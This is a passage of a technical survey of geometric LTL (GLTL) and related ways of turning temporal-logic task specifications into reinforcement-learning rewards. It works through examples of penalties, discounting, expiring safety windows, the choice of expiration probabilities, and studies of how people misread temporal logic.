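Other methods translate LTL into discounted rewards with adjustable discount factors. The scheme by Bozkurt, Wang, Zavlanos and Pajic converts the formula into an automaton and rewards the agent whenever the automaton enters an accepting state. As the discount factors approach their limit, the best policy for these rewards becomes the best policy for the LTL formula. This is an advantage over GLTL, whose nested formulas may not converge to LTL. Yang and colleagues proved in 2023 that the scheme is PAC-learnable for any fixed discount factors. Some factors short of the limit already give the LTL-optimal policy, but which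 ones do depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

More recent work replaces discounted rewards with the long-run average reward per step. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that every LTL objective can be translated into an average-reward objective in a way that preserves the optimal policies, if the rewards can depend on a finite memory of the past. Without memory, some LTL objectives have no such translation.

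Memory matters in a variant of the two-action example where the agent can return to g after leaving it. A run that leaves g once, then returns to g and stays there forever, violates □g. But if each step in g gives a reward of 1, the run's average reward is still 1. A penalty for leaving wouldn't change this, because a single penalty has no effect on an infinite average. A reward machine can record that the agent has left g and give no reward from then on.

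The 2024 paper also gives an algorithm for learning with average rewards and proves that it converges to an optimal policy, even in environments where the agent's choices can lead it into separate regions that it never leaves. LTL objectives are therefore learnable in the limit. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) likewise describes the guarantee as asymptotic. The policy becomes optimal as the number of samples goes to infinity, but the guarantee gives no number of samples after which the policy is known to be good enough.

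This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, and the original two-action example shows why average rewards can't avoid it. If each step in g gives a reward of 1, the long-run average is 1 for an action that never leaves g and 0 for an action that leaves it once in a million tries. These are also the two actions' probabilities of satisfying □g.

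## Whether the specifications are independent of the environment

The title of the 2017 paper calls GLTL specifications environment-independent. This could mean that a formula compiles into correct rewards in any environment, even when the transition probabilities are unknown. It could also mean that one formula leads to the behaviour the designer wants in every environment. GLTL has the first property, but the same formula can lead to unwanted behaviour when the environment changes. Littman and colleagues base their argument on a small example in which ordinary rewards fail.

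### A task that no penalty expresses

An agent has to reach a goal without first entering a bad state, such as a collision with a wall. It makes a single choice between two actions:

- a₁ leads through a bad state for one step, and then to the goal.
- a₂ leads with probability 1 − p to a harmless state, and from there to the goal. With probability p the agent slips into a different bad state and stays there forever.

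Since a₁ always fails and a₂ succeeds with probability 1 − p, the agent should choose a₂ whenever p is below 1.

Suppose the designer uses rewards instead, with a discount factor of 0.8, a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of r for every step in a bad state. The agent reaches the goal at step 2 if it gets there at all, which is worth 0.8² = 0.64. With a₁ it pays one penalty at step 1, worth 0.8r. A slip costs a penalty at step 1 and at every later step, which adds up to r(0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 4r. The two actions are therefore worth

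a₁: 0.64 − 0.8r

a₂: 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr

and a₂ is better when r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

If p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. If p is 0.19, the penalty has to exceed 3.04. Once p reaches 0.2, the left side of the condition is zero or negative, so no positive penalty works. The paper shows this failure with p = 0.3, where the condition holds only if r is below −0.48, which means rewarding the agent for entering bad states. Littman and colleagues mention this solution in a footnote and reject it because it would cause other problems.

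Penalties fail here because they depend on the expected discounted number of bad steps, which is 0.8 for a₁ and 4p for a₂. Above p = 0.2, this number is higher for a₂, even though a₂ is the only action that can avoid bad steps altogether. The problem is worse for a more far-sighted agent, because penalties stop working at p = 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, they fail when the agent slips one time in a hundred.

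Under the GLTL formula ¬bad U_θ goal, a₁ scores 0 and a₂ scores (1 − θ)²(1 − p). The agent therefore chooses a₂ for every p below 1, whatever the value of θ. The text of the 2017 paper has a₁ here, which is a misprint.

Littman and colleagues admit that the example is a bit contrived and say they have seen the same problem in large and natural state spaces, but they describe none. They also conclude that no reward function works at p = 0.3, but their argument covers only rewards that penalize both bad states equally. A penalty of 1 for the bad state on the way to the goal and none for the trap gives a₁ a value of −0.16 and a₂ a value of 0.64(1 − p), which is the right order for every p below 1. However, the designer has to know which bad state is the trap to write that reward, whereas the formula requires only that both be labeled *bad*. If the two states swapped places, the same reward would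 make a₁ the better choice.

### Memory and termination

Rewards can also handle the example without temporal logic if the run ends at the first bad state. No penalty is needed, because an agent that enters one loses its chance of the goal reward. The table compares this fix with the others.

| Scheme | Value of a₁ | Value of a₂ | a₂ is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty r at every bad step | 0.64 − 0.8r | 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr | r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p |
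| Penalty r at the first bad step only | 0.64 − 0.8r | 0.64(1 − p) − 0.8pr | r(1 − p) > 0.8p |
| Run ends at the first bad step, no penalty | 0 | 0.64(1 − p) | p < 1 |
| ¬bad U_θ goal | 0 | (1 − θ)²(1 − p) | p < 1 |

With θ = 0.2, the last two rows are identical.

Another solution is to record in one bit of memory whether the agent has entered a bad state, and to withhold the goal reward if it has. Dropping the discount factor to 0 when the agent enters a bad state has the same effect. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), which studies tasks that reward functions cannot capture, mentions earlier work that lets the discount factor vary between transitions in this way.

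Littman and colleagues largely concede the point. They attribute GLTL's success to the extra memory, which lets the reward depend on whether the agent has already met a bad state. They describe a penalty at the first encounter only. This is not quite enough, because the necessary penalty still depends on p, as the second row of the table shows. It is 0.34 for p = 0.3 and 7.2 for p = 0.9, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. The compiled machine works better than they describe, because it rejects at the first bad state and so cancels the goal reward as well.

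The example is therefore evidence for memory and termination, and GLTL is one of several ways to provide them. Its advantage is that the designer doesn't have to work out by hand what the agent must remember, which matters little when one bit is enough but much more for a task with many goals. A designer can also make a new mistake in every hand-written machine. The 2017 compilation tables contained an error too, but someone has to correct it only once.

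### What rewards without memory cannot express

Four years later, Littman co-wrote a more general study of the same limits, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). It considers rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. It defines a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of runs of a given length. For each definition, it identifies tasks that no such reward captures.

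One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. If a reward makes both policies optimal, both actions are optimal in both states, so using the same action everywhere is optimal too. A formula could express this task if the labels also recorded the agent's actions, because the compiled machine could remember which action the agent used in each state. A reward machine could do the same.

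Such tasks are not rare in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, usually in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, rewards could express only some of the sets, and they could express fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from each other.

If the designer knows the environment completely, including its transition probabilities, an efficient algorithm can decide whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, construct it. The algorithm also works for a finite list of known environments with the same states and actions. For some tasks, however, a suitable reward exists in each of several environments, but no single reward works in all of them. Abel and colleagues conclude that the designer has to know exactly which environment the agent will face. Their proof supports an objection close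 to the one in the 2017 paper, but it covers only rewards without memory, so it doesn't favour GLTL over reward machines.

### Correct rewards for unknown probabilities

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact test for translations from one kind of task specification to another. The translator may use the environment's states, actions, initial state and labels, but not its transition probabilities. Every policy that is optimal for the new specification must also be optimal for the original one, whatever those probabilities are. A broader version also lets the translator change the environment, as long as a learner can simulate the changed environment by taking steps in the original.

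GLTL's joint MDP passes the broader test because the learner can simulate it without knowing the environment's transition probabilities, and its expected reward equals the probability of satisfying the formula. The same policies therefore maximize both. This holds for every formula under the 2017 construction and for every finite environment with suitable labels.

Discounted rewards cannot meet either test's requirement for plain LTL if the environment stays unchanged, even for a formula as simple as ◇goal. Suppose a robot can jump a gap, which takes it to the goal at the next step with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it stuck forever. It can instead wait for a lift, which arrives with probability q at each step and takes it to the goal. For any q > 0, waiting succeeds with probability 1, so it is the better choice under LTL.

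Now give the robot a discounted reward of +1 for reaching the goal. The values depend on both γ and q:

| Discount factor γ | Lift's chance of arriving, q | Value of jumping | Value of the lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Raising γ to 0.9999 corrects the choice for the faster lift, but a slower lift makes it wrong again. Without knowing q, the designer can't be certain that any discount factor is high enough.

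Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward avoids this problem, even one that depends on the entire history. Their proof uses the fact that rewards after some step t are too small to affect the choice. If the safe action almost always keeps the agent waiting for longer than t steps, its value is almost the same as that of never reaching the goal. The reward must make a certain, immediate success better than never reaching the goal, so it also makes a sufficiently good gamble better than a long but certain wait.

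This is why translations of LTL into discounted rewards need parameters that depend on the unknown transition probabilities, as Alur and colleagues note in their 2023 paper on discounted LTL. GLTL can be compiled without such parameters, but only because it changes the task. With θ = 0.01, the formula ◇_θ goal gives jumping a score of 0.89 and the faster lift 0.49, as in the first row of the table. Jumping is therefore correct under the GLTL formula, though it is wrong under the LTL formula with the same operators. The designer still has to choose θ, and whether that choice leads to the LTL-optimal behaviour still depends on q. Yang and colleagues accordingly class GLTL among objectives that use LTL's operators with a different meaning, separately from methods that approach LTL as their parameters approach a limit.

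Long-run average rewards come closer to a translation of LTL. For a simple "always" or "eventually" formula, one reward machine that reads only labels works in every environment. Alur and colleagues show that no such machine exists for "always eventually b". Their example compares two actions. The first certainly leads to a place where b holds very rarely but infinitely often. The second probably leads to a place where b holds at every step, but may lead to a dead end. Under LTL, the first action is better, but for any machine that reads only labels, some version of this environment gives the second a higher average reward.

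*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* avoids this obstacle with machines that read the environment's states and actions as well as its labels. Its translation doesn't need the transition probabilities, but it has to build a new machine for each set of states. A GLTL formula compiles into one specification MDP that reads only labels, so the same machine works in every environment. In this respect GLTL is more independent of the environment than any exact translation of LTL into average rewards can be, but its formulas have a different meaning from LTL's.

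### Environment-generic objectives

In their 2023 paper, Yang and colleagues define what it means to state an objective separately from any environment. A labelling function assigns to each state and action an element of a set F, whose members they call features. An environment-generic objective ξ is then a function that gives a score to every infinite sequence of features:

ξ: F^ω → ℝ

F^ω is the set of infinite sequences of elements of F, and ℝ is the set of real numbers. Each environment has its own labelling function, which turns ξ into an objective for that environment. One of the paper's examples is reaching a goal in a grid, an objective that does not depend on the grid's size or the available moves.

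Both GLTL and discounted reward fit this definition. In GLTL, the features are sets of true propositions, and the score of a trace is its satisfaction probability. In discounted reward, the features are numbers, the labelling function is the reward function, and the score is the usual discounted sum. Being environment-generic therefore doesn't distinguish GLTL from rewards, because the definition puts everything that changes between environments into the labelling function.

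The two languages differ in what a designer has to know to write that function. In the example with a₁ and a₂, a designer can mark the bad states by inspecting each state on its own, but to choose the penalty r, they also need to know the slip probability p and solve the MDP. GLTL replaces a numerical judgement about the whole environment with a factual one about each state. This is an advantage, though the designer still has to label the states.

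### Labels that change their meaning

A formula can lead to the same behaviour everywhere only if its labels mean the same thing everywhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how this can fail. An engineer trains a robot's perception system to recognize grass and dirt paths, then writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while avoiding grass. The robot later encounters lava. Its perception system was not trained on lava and classifies it arbitrarily, so the robot may drive straight through.

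The formula ¬grass U_θ target would not keep a robot out of lava. If the system labels lava as dirt, a run through the lava satisfies the formula even though the lava destroys the robot. Even a perfect lava detector wouldn't help, because the formula doesn't mention lava. The designer would have to foresee the danger and add lava to the formula.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues respond by treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, to be interpreted in light of the environment for which the designer wrote it. They represent a reward by a list of weights w on features such as grass, dirt and lava. They then assume that a designer whose true weights are w chooses the written weights w̃ with a probability proportional to

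exp(β × E[true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment])

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and E is the expected value. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible w.

If the training environment has no lava, the weight on lava does not affect behaviour there. The written reward therefore gives the robot no information about that weight, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as before. A cautious planner then avoids lava because it might be very bad.

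They tested this method in small grid worlds where lava appears only after the designer has written the reward. In one variation, two sensors that gave matching readings during training give different readings for some cells, which one classifies as grass and the other as the target. A robot that takes the written reward literally goes to those cells, while the cautious robot goes to a target that both sensors recognize. The method clearly outperformed literal interpretation in these experiments, but it requires a description of the training environment, and the exact calculation is so demanding that they had to use approximations.

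Later work still treats a reward as specific to the environment it was written for. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes the same assumption about designers, with features that are either hand-coded or learned. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and an algorithm combines them into one that should also work in other environments. The 2017 paper takes almost the opposite approach, comparing a specification to a program that should run unchanged on every input.

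The same interpretation could in principle apply to formulas. In a yard without lava, ¬grass U_θ target and ¬(grass ∨ lava) U_θ target lead to identical behaviour, so a robot that knows the designer tested the formula in such a yard has no reason to rule out the second. Littman and colleagues mention learning task specifications from behaviour as future work, but they don't propose interpreting a written formula this way.

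### Steps of different lengths

The expiration probability θ applies to each step, so the length of a window in seconds depends on how long a step takes. With θ = 0.01, a robot that makes one decision per second has a mean window of 100 seconds. If an engineer upgrades its controller to ten decisions per second, the mean window shrinks to 10 seconds. For a dock one minute away, the satisfaction probability of ◇_θ dock drops from 0.55 to 0.002, although the robot moves as before.

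The correction is simple if all steps are equally long. When each old step becomes m new ones, the new expiration probability has to be

θ′ = 1 − (1 − θ)^(1/m)

which is about 0.001 for θ = 0.01 and m = 10.

No single θ works if steps differ in length within one environment. Suppose a robot can choose between one action that takes a minute and three moves that take a second each. With θ = 0.01, the long action scores 0.99 and the three short moves score 0.97, so the robot chooses the slower option.

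Plain LTL doesn't have this problem if the formula avoids "next". Splitting every step into ten repeats each label ten times, which doesn't change whether a formula built from "always", "eventually" and "until" is true. GLTL's time limits remove a kind of environment independence that most LTL formulas have.

### Grids and buildings of different sizes

In the 2017 example, a₂ is the better action at every θ because a₁ always fails. But when the choice is between a safe route and a faster, riskier one, the better choice can depend on θ.

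Suppose the safe route takes n steps and always reaches the goal. The other route is k steps shorter, but the robot crashes on it with probability d. Under ¬crash U_θ goal, the satisfaction probabilities are

safe route: (1 − θ)^n

risky route: (1 − d)(1 − θ)^(n−k)

The robot takes the risky route when d < 1 − (1 − θ)^k. The total length n cancels out, so only the number of steps saved matters. This calculation, which does not come from the 2017 paper, gives the following limits on the crash probability that the robot accepts:

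| Steps saved, k | θ = 0.01 | θ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |

Suppose the shortcut saves 10 steps and has a crash probability of 30%. With θ = 0.01, the robot takes the safe route. An engineer then divides each grid cell into ten smaller steps along the direction of travel to make the model more precise. The building, the robot and the total crash probability stay the same, but the shortcut now saves 100 steps, so the robot takes it. To restore the original choice, the engineer has to reduce θ to about 0.001.

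This shows that no single θ suits every environment. The resolution of a grid is a modelling decision and should not affect how much danger the designer is willing to accept. Discounted rewards have the same weakness. If a crash ends the run without a penalty, a reward for reaching the goal, discounted by γ = 1 − θ per step, gives exactly the same limits.

Stating the mean window in seconds and calculating θ from the duration of a step would solve the problem for different controllers and grid resolutions, but not for buildings of different sizes. In a building ten times as large, a detour that took 10 steps really does take 100, and a robot with θ = 0.01 would accept a crash probability of up to 63% to avoid the detour. A designer who considers this too dangerous has to choose a smaller θ, which requires knowing roughly how large the building is.

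The experiments by Littman and colleagues don't test whether the specifications are independent of the environment. Their two coloured grids use the same formula and differ in layout, but both have 25 cells.

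## How well the meaning matches what a designer intends

Designers rarely think in expiration probabilities. They want a parcel delivered by noon, or soon, and the robot kept out of the water for as long as it is in the building. GLTL uses a geometric window for all of these goals, and it suits some of them much better than others. Figures below with no named source are new calculations from the published definitions.

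### Deadlines and "soon"

An expiring "eventually" exactly expresses the urgency of a task that has a fixed chance of becoming impossible at each step. Suppose a passenger waiting for a taxi gives up with probability 0.01 each minute, however long they have already waited. With one-minute steps and θ = 0.01, the satisfaction probability of ◇_θ pickup is the chance that the passenger is still there when the taxi arrives, so maximizing it correctly favors faster pickups.

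A geometric window doesn't match what people usually mean by "soon", because the probability of arriving in time falls fastest at the start. Someone who asks for a parcel within an hour or two hardly cares whether it takes ten minutes or twenty, but cares a lot whether it takes one hour or four. With a mean window of 100 steps, arriving at step 10 instead of step 0 lowers that probability by 0.096, while arriving at step 110 instead of step 100 lowers it by only 0.035.

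In the 2023 event form, a designer can move the loss to a later point by writing the operator twice. In ◇_θ ◇_θ goal, the second window in effect starts when the first one closes, so the time limit is the sum of two geometric numbers. If the goal first appears at step n, the satisfaction probability is

(1 − θ)^n × (1 + nθ)

The table compares one window with two windows of half the length.

| Goal first appears at step | One "eventually", θ = 0.01 | Two nested, θ = 0.02 each |
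|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Adding more copies of "eventually" with shorter windows brings the limit closer to an exact deadline, but never makes it exact. This method fails in the 2017 construction, where an inner window restarts when it closes, so the second "eventually" has no effect.

The preference for speed distorts the task when delay does no harm. For example, a robot will choose a shortcut with a real chance of crashing over a safe route if the shortcut saves enough steps. Littman and colleagues mention that policies tend to satisfy formulas quickly, but they don't treat this as a fault.

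*Planning with State Abstractions for Non-Markovian Task Specifications* (Oh, Patel et al., 2019) handles speed separately. Its method translates a plain LTL formula into an automaton and splits the task into subproblems, each with a large reward for progress, a large penalty for breaking the formula's conditions and a small negative reward for each step. From the resulting plans, the algorithm chooses the one with the fewest actions. Speed is therefore secondary as long as the penalty is large enough, but someone has to choose that penalty, and GLTL was supposed to remove this kind of guesswork.

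### Safety rules that lapse

A natural way to ask for a careful delivery is "always no spill, and eventually deliver":

□_θ ¬spill ∧ ◇_θ delivered

With θ = 0.01 for both operators, in about 39% of runs the safety window closes before a 50-step delivery ends, and after that the formula no longer forbids a spill.

Suppose the robot comes to a fork at step 25. One branch is dry and takes another 25 steps. The other takes 5 steps but leads through a spill at step 26. If the safety window has already closed, as it has in 22% of the runs that get this far, an agent trained on the joint MDP takes the wet branch, because this raises its probability of delivering in time from 0.78 to 0.95. Its overall satisfaction probability is 0.635, compared with 0.605 for a robot that always stays dry, so the formula rewards driving through the spill once the window has closed.

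The formula ¬spill U_θ delivered, "no spill until delivered", fixes this fault. If its window closes before delivery, the run fails, so the rule against spilling never expires while the task can still succeed. Another fix is to keep the first formula but lengthen its safety window to a mean of 5,000 steps. The table gives the satisfaction probabilities of four runs, with θ = 0.01 for every operator except the lengthened one.

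| Run | Always no spill, and eventually deliver | No spill until delivered | First formula with the longer safety window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, delivers at step 50 | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.605 |
| Through the spill at step 26, delivers at step 30 | 0.170 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Delivers at step 50, enters a spill at step 60 on the way back | 0.274 | 0.605 | 0.007 |
| Dry, never delivers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows what "until" leaves open. Its machine accepts at the delivery, so the robot may drive home through the water at no cost. A designer who cares about the return trip can extend the rule to its end:

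¬spill U_θ (delivered ∧ (¬spill U_θ home))

Under this formula, both versions of GLTL forbid any spill before the agent reaches home, and they differ only in how strongly they penalize a slow return.

An "until" specification also gives the robot no reason to stop rather than drive through the water if no dry route exists, because every policy then scores 0. It doesn't discourage further spills after the first either, because the run has already failed. For a rule with no natural end, such as staying out of a nursery, the designer has to rely on a long "always" window.

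Gopalan, Arumugam and colleagues (2018), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Language Grounding of Non-Markovian Task Specifications*, describe a simulated robot that seems to have stopped following its specification partway through a task. The robot could scan a table for blocks and move a block to a bin, and new blocks could appear during a scan. Its task was to put only non-red blocks in the bin. With a discount factor of 0.99, it left red blocks alone at first but picked one up after about 5 to 10 blocks had appeared. The researchers attribute this to the limited duration of GLTL formulas and note that a higher discount factor would postpone the mistake but slow planning.

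That explanation is plausible, but the formula itself may be to blame. It is

□((S U ¬NR) ∧ ◇NR)

where S tests whether the robot has scanned the table, and NR tests whether all blocks except the red ones are in the bin. If NR doesn't also require the red blocks to stay out of the bin, moving one violates nothing, even in plain LTL. The timing fits a lapse only loosely. If each block took one scan and one move, 5 to 10 blocks would be 10 to 20 steps, and a window with a mean of 100 steps closes that early in only about 10% to 18% of runs. The paper doesn't give the number of steps, so its experiment can't settle which explanation is right.

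### Whether the agent should see a window close

At the fork, the robot drives through the water only when it knows that the safety window has closed. It can see the windows in the 2017 joint MDP, but not under the 2023 objective of Yang and colleagues. For "always p and eventually not p", seeing the windows raised the best satisfaction probability from 0.25 to about 0.5.

A higher chance of satisfying the formula isn't necessarily better for the designer. Suppose the wet branch is the only way to the delivery point. An agent that sees the windows stops in front of the spill, waits for the safety rule to expire, and then drives through. From the fork, it succeeds 47% of the time. In plain LTL the task is impossible in that building, and a designer would probably prefer to be told about the obstacle instead.

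The robot behaves better at the original fork when the windows are hidden from it. Without knowing whether the rule still applies, it compares 0.605 for the dry branch with 0.170 for the wet one and always takes the dry branch. But if the fork comes 169 steps or more into the run, the safety window has probably closed, and the robot does better by taking the wet branch, even with the windows hidden.

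The reading a designer should want depends on what the expiry stands for. If it stands for a real event that the robot can detect, such as a customer cancelling an order, that event belongs in the labelling function, so that the robot reacts to the cancellation itself and not to a random number. If θ only expresses a dislike of delay, or a rule that needn't hold forever, nothing happens in the world when a window closes, so hidden windows seem the better match. A robot that sees the windows may enter the water one day and avoid it the next, in the same building and with the same orders, which makes it hard to test.

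Hidden windows are harder to plan for, though. Geometric windows let the agent ignore elapsed time only if it knows which windows are open. The robot that switches branches at step 169, for example, has to count steps. The problem doesn't arise for a single operator over propositions, because the run ends when its window closes.

A designer could also train the agent on the joint MDP and then switch off the expiries at deployment, so that the robot always acts as if every window were open. It would always stay dry at the fork, but it would wait forever in front of a spill that blocks the only route. Neither GLTL paper proposes this, and the resulting policy may not be optimal under either reading, so it would need separate testing.

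### Choosing θ for each operator

Littman and colleagues don't say how to choose expiration probabilities. The calculations so far suggest a procedure that starts from times and risks a designer can judge:

1. Fix the length of a step in seconds, and convert every time scale into steps.
2. For "eventually" and "until", decide what a delay is worth. If the robot should accept a detour of k steps to avoid an extra failure probability of d, θ must be at most 1 − (1 − d)^(1/k).
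3. For "always", decide how many steps n the rule has to last and what probability δ of an early lapse is tolerable. θ must then be at most 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/n), or roughly δ/n.
4. For an operator inside another, calculate the scores of a few runs under the version of GLTL that the software uses. A long outer window around short inner ones can reverse the meaning of patrolling and stabilising formulas.

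The windows can be surprisingly long. Suppose a step lasts one second, and the robot should accept a ten-minute detour to avoid a 1% chance of a crash. By the second rule, θ can be at most about 0.000017, so the mean window must be nearly 17 hours or longer, even though the task may take only minutes. A safety rule that must last an eight-hour shift, with at most a 0.1% chance of lapsing early, needs a mean window of about 333 days. Longer windows also require more training data, so the designer may have to accept a higher risk of a lapse or, if the rule has a natural end, use "until".

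An "until" doesn't need the third rule, because its safety condition applies until the task succeeds or fails. The designer only has to choose θ to reflect how undesirable delay is.

Before training, the designer should check whether the software expects the probability of expiring or of continuing. The μ of the 2017 paper can mean either, and the discount factor of 0.99 that Gopalan and colleagues use is a probability of continuing. If someone enters 0.99 as an expiration probability, the mean window is about one step. A one-line test can detect this mistake by checking that ◇_θ goal scores 0.904 when θ = 0.01 and the goal is at step 10.

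Scoring a handful of invented runs also helps, as in the table for the delivery robot. These should include an idle run, a slow but correct one and one that breaks a rule late. If a bad run scores as high as a good one, the formula or one of its time limits is wrong. This takes much less work than finding the fault in a trained robot, but the designer has to think of the bad run first.

### How people misread temporal logic

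All this assumes that designers understand the formulas they write. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption for plain LTL in *Little Tricky Logic*. Two of them had attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and nobody in the audience noticed.

The study had four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students in an applied logic course wrote questions and answered each other's, which produced a list of likely misconceptions. The later rounds tested 57 students, 29 researchers who had used LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated English sentences into LTL, translated formulas into English, and judged whether a trace satisfied a formula. The table shows the share of wrong translations.

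| Group | English to LTL | LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

In every group, writing formulas, which is what a task designer does, was harder than reading them. The most common writing mistake was a misplaced or, more often, missing "always", which occurred in 47 of the 285 formulas from the 57 students. When reading "until", about half of these students and nine of the eleven who thought aloud overlooked that the second condition must eventually come true. In four answers, researchers treated "eventually" as if it applied only to the first suitable moment.

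These numbers are limited evidence because all the students took the same course at one university and each researcher answered only nine questions. No participant had a concrete system to specify or a tool to check their formulas. Greenman and colleagues point out that a tool might not help, because the system and the formula can contain the same mistake.

*STL* (2023) studied a related skill, using temporal logic specifications to judge whether a system is safe and will do its job. Its participants included people with no training in formal methods. It concludes that such specifications are not inherently easy to interpret, and that experts in formal methods overestimate how easy they are. A designer's confidence in a formula is therefore weak evidence that the formula is right.

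Neither study tested GLTL, and Greenman and colleagues warn against simply reusing their questions for another logic. But GLTL has the same operators and nesting, so people will probably make the same mistakes. It also requires a number on every operator and has two meanings for nested formulas, and no one has tested how well people cope with either.

Misreading a formula can have different consequences than it does in LTL. A robot that never spills but never delivers scores 0 on ¬spill U_θ delivered. A designer who believes the formula permits this behaviour would have to add "or always no spill" to permit it. A designer who believes "eventually" means the first suitable moment will miss the fault that lets a spinning pendulum score well on ◇□upright.

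Greenman and colleagues repeatedly saw the mistake of writing □red U ¬red where red U ¬red would have been enough. In LTL, the mistaken formula is false whenever the red light is on at the start. If the light is on for ten steps and then goes off, with θ = 0.01 for both operators, the 2017 construction gives the mistaken formula a satisfaction probability of 0.904, the same as the correct formula, so the designer would not notice the error. The event form gives the mistaken formula a probability of 0.009. An agent trained on the event form would have a strong reason to switch the light off immediately.

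### Translating English commands into GLTL

People can avoid the notation by giving commands in English. Gopalan and colleagues trained neural networks to translate such commands into GLTL. They chose GLTL because ordinary MDP planners can solve the resulting tasks, and they left other variants of LTL to future work.

The commands came from online workers, who saw pictures and short videos of a robot's behaviour and wrote one sentence that would produce it. They wrote 501 commands covering 15 formulas for a robot moving between coloured rooms, and 345 covering 2 formulas for the block-sorting robot. Another 356 commands from an earlier dataset were added to the room set. Swapping the colours then expanded the room set to 3,382 commands with 39 formulas and the block set to 745 commands with 5.

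The workers tended to describe what the robot should do and leave out what it should avoid. When they were shown a robot that goes to the green room and avoids the yellow one, they often named the rooms it should pass through instead. Gopalan and colleagues relabelled these commands to match what people had written. A robot that follows such a command may have no rule about the yellow room, even though the picture was meant to show the robot avoiding it.

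In cross-validation, where each part of the data serves in turn as the test set, the networks produced the right formula for about 93% of the original room commands and 86% to 87% of the original block commands. On the expanded sets, they did so for about 95% of room commands and 93% to 94% of block commands. They did much worse on formulas missing from the training data, which the paper calls an open challenge. Long commands sometimes led to invalid formulas. Other errors swapped two rooms, so the robot would have avoided its destination and gone to the forbidden room.

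In a physical test, a small wheeled robot received spoken commands in an area with four coloured rooms. It planned in real time and carried out commands such as going through the yellow room to the blue one. The paper describes this as a demonstration and gives no success rate.

The accuracy figures measure agreement with a reference formula, and the reference formula can itself be wrong. For "Go to the blue room but avoid the red room", the paper prints

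◇B ∧ ¬□R

The second part means "not always in the red room". A robot that starts outside the red room satisfies it immediately and may then walk through that room. The intended formula is presumably ◇B ∧ □¬R. Both of the paper's printed examples of avoidance contain this mistake. The physical robot's tasks also included avoiding rooms, so the mistake may be confined to the printed table. If the training data also contained it, a network could score 100% without ever producing a formula that forbids a room.

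Even with □¬R, the lapsing rule described above would apply to the robot. "Avoid the red room until you reach the blue one" would be safer. The printed formulas also omit expiration probabilities, so the networks didn't have to learn the difference between "soon" and "sometime today". The researchers set the time limits themselves.

A patent on the translation method, *Sequence-to-sequence language grounding of non-Markovian task specifications* (2021), names geometric LTL in its first claim. By then, the Brown University group had switched to plain LTL. Oh and colleagues adopted the translation network but not geometric LTL, and did not explain the change in their paper. They collected 810 commands from 120 workers for 27 formulas, expanded them to 6,185 commands with 343 formulas, and tested the system on a drone. Their network made errors with word order, sometimes translating "until you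 go to landmark 1, always avoid the blue room" as an instruction to avoid the landmark until reaching the blue room.

Patel, Pavlick and Tellex (2020), in *Grounding Language to Non-Markovian Tasks with No Supervision of Task Specifications*, also used plain LTL. Because sentences paired with formulas are hard to collect, their system learned from sentences paired with examples of the robot's path. In principle this also avoids errors in reference formulas, since nobody has to write any.

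GLTL seems to have no published applications from 2025 or 2026. Newer work uses plain LTL, as in SpecRLBench, or explicit clocks, as in *About Time*.
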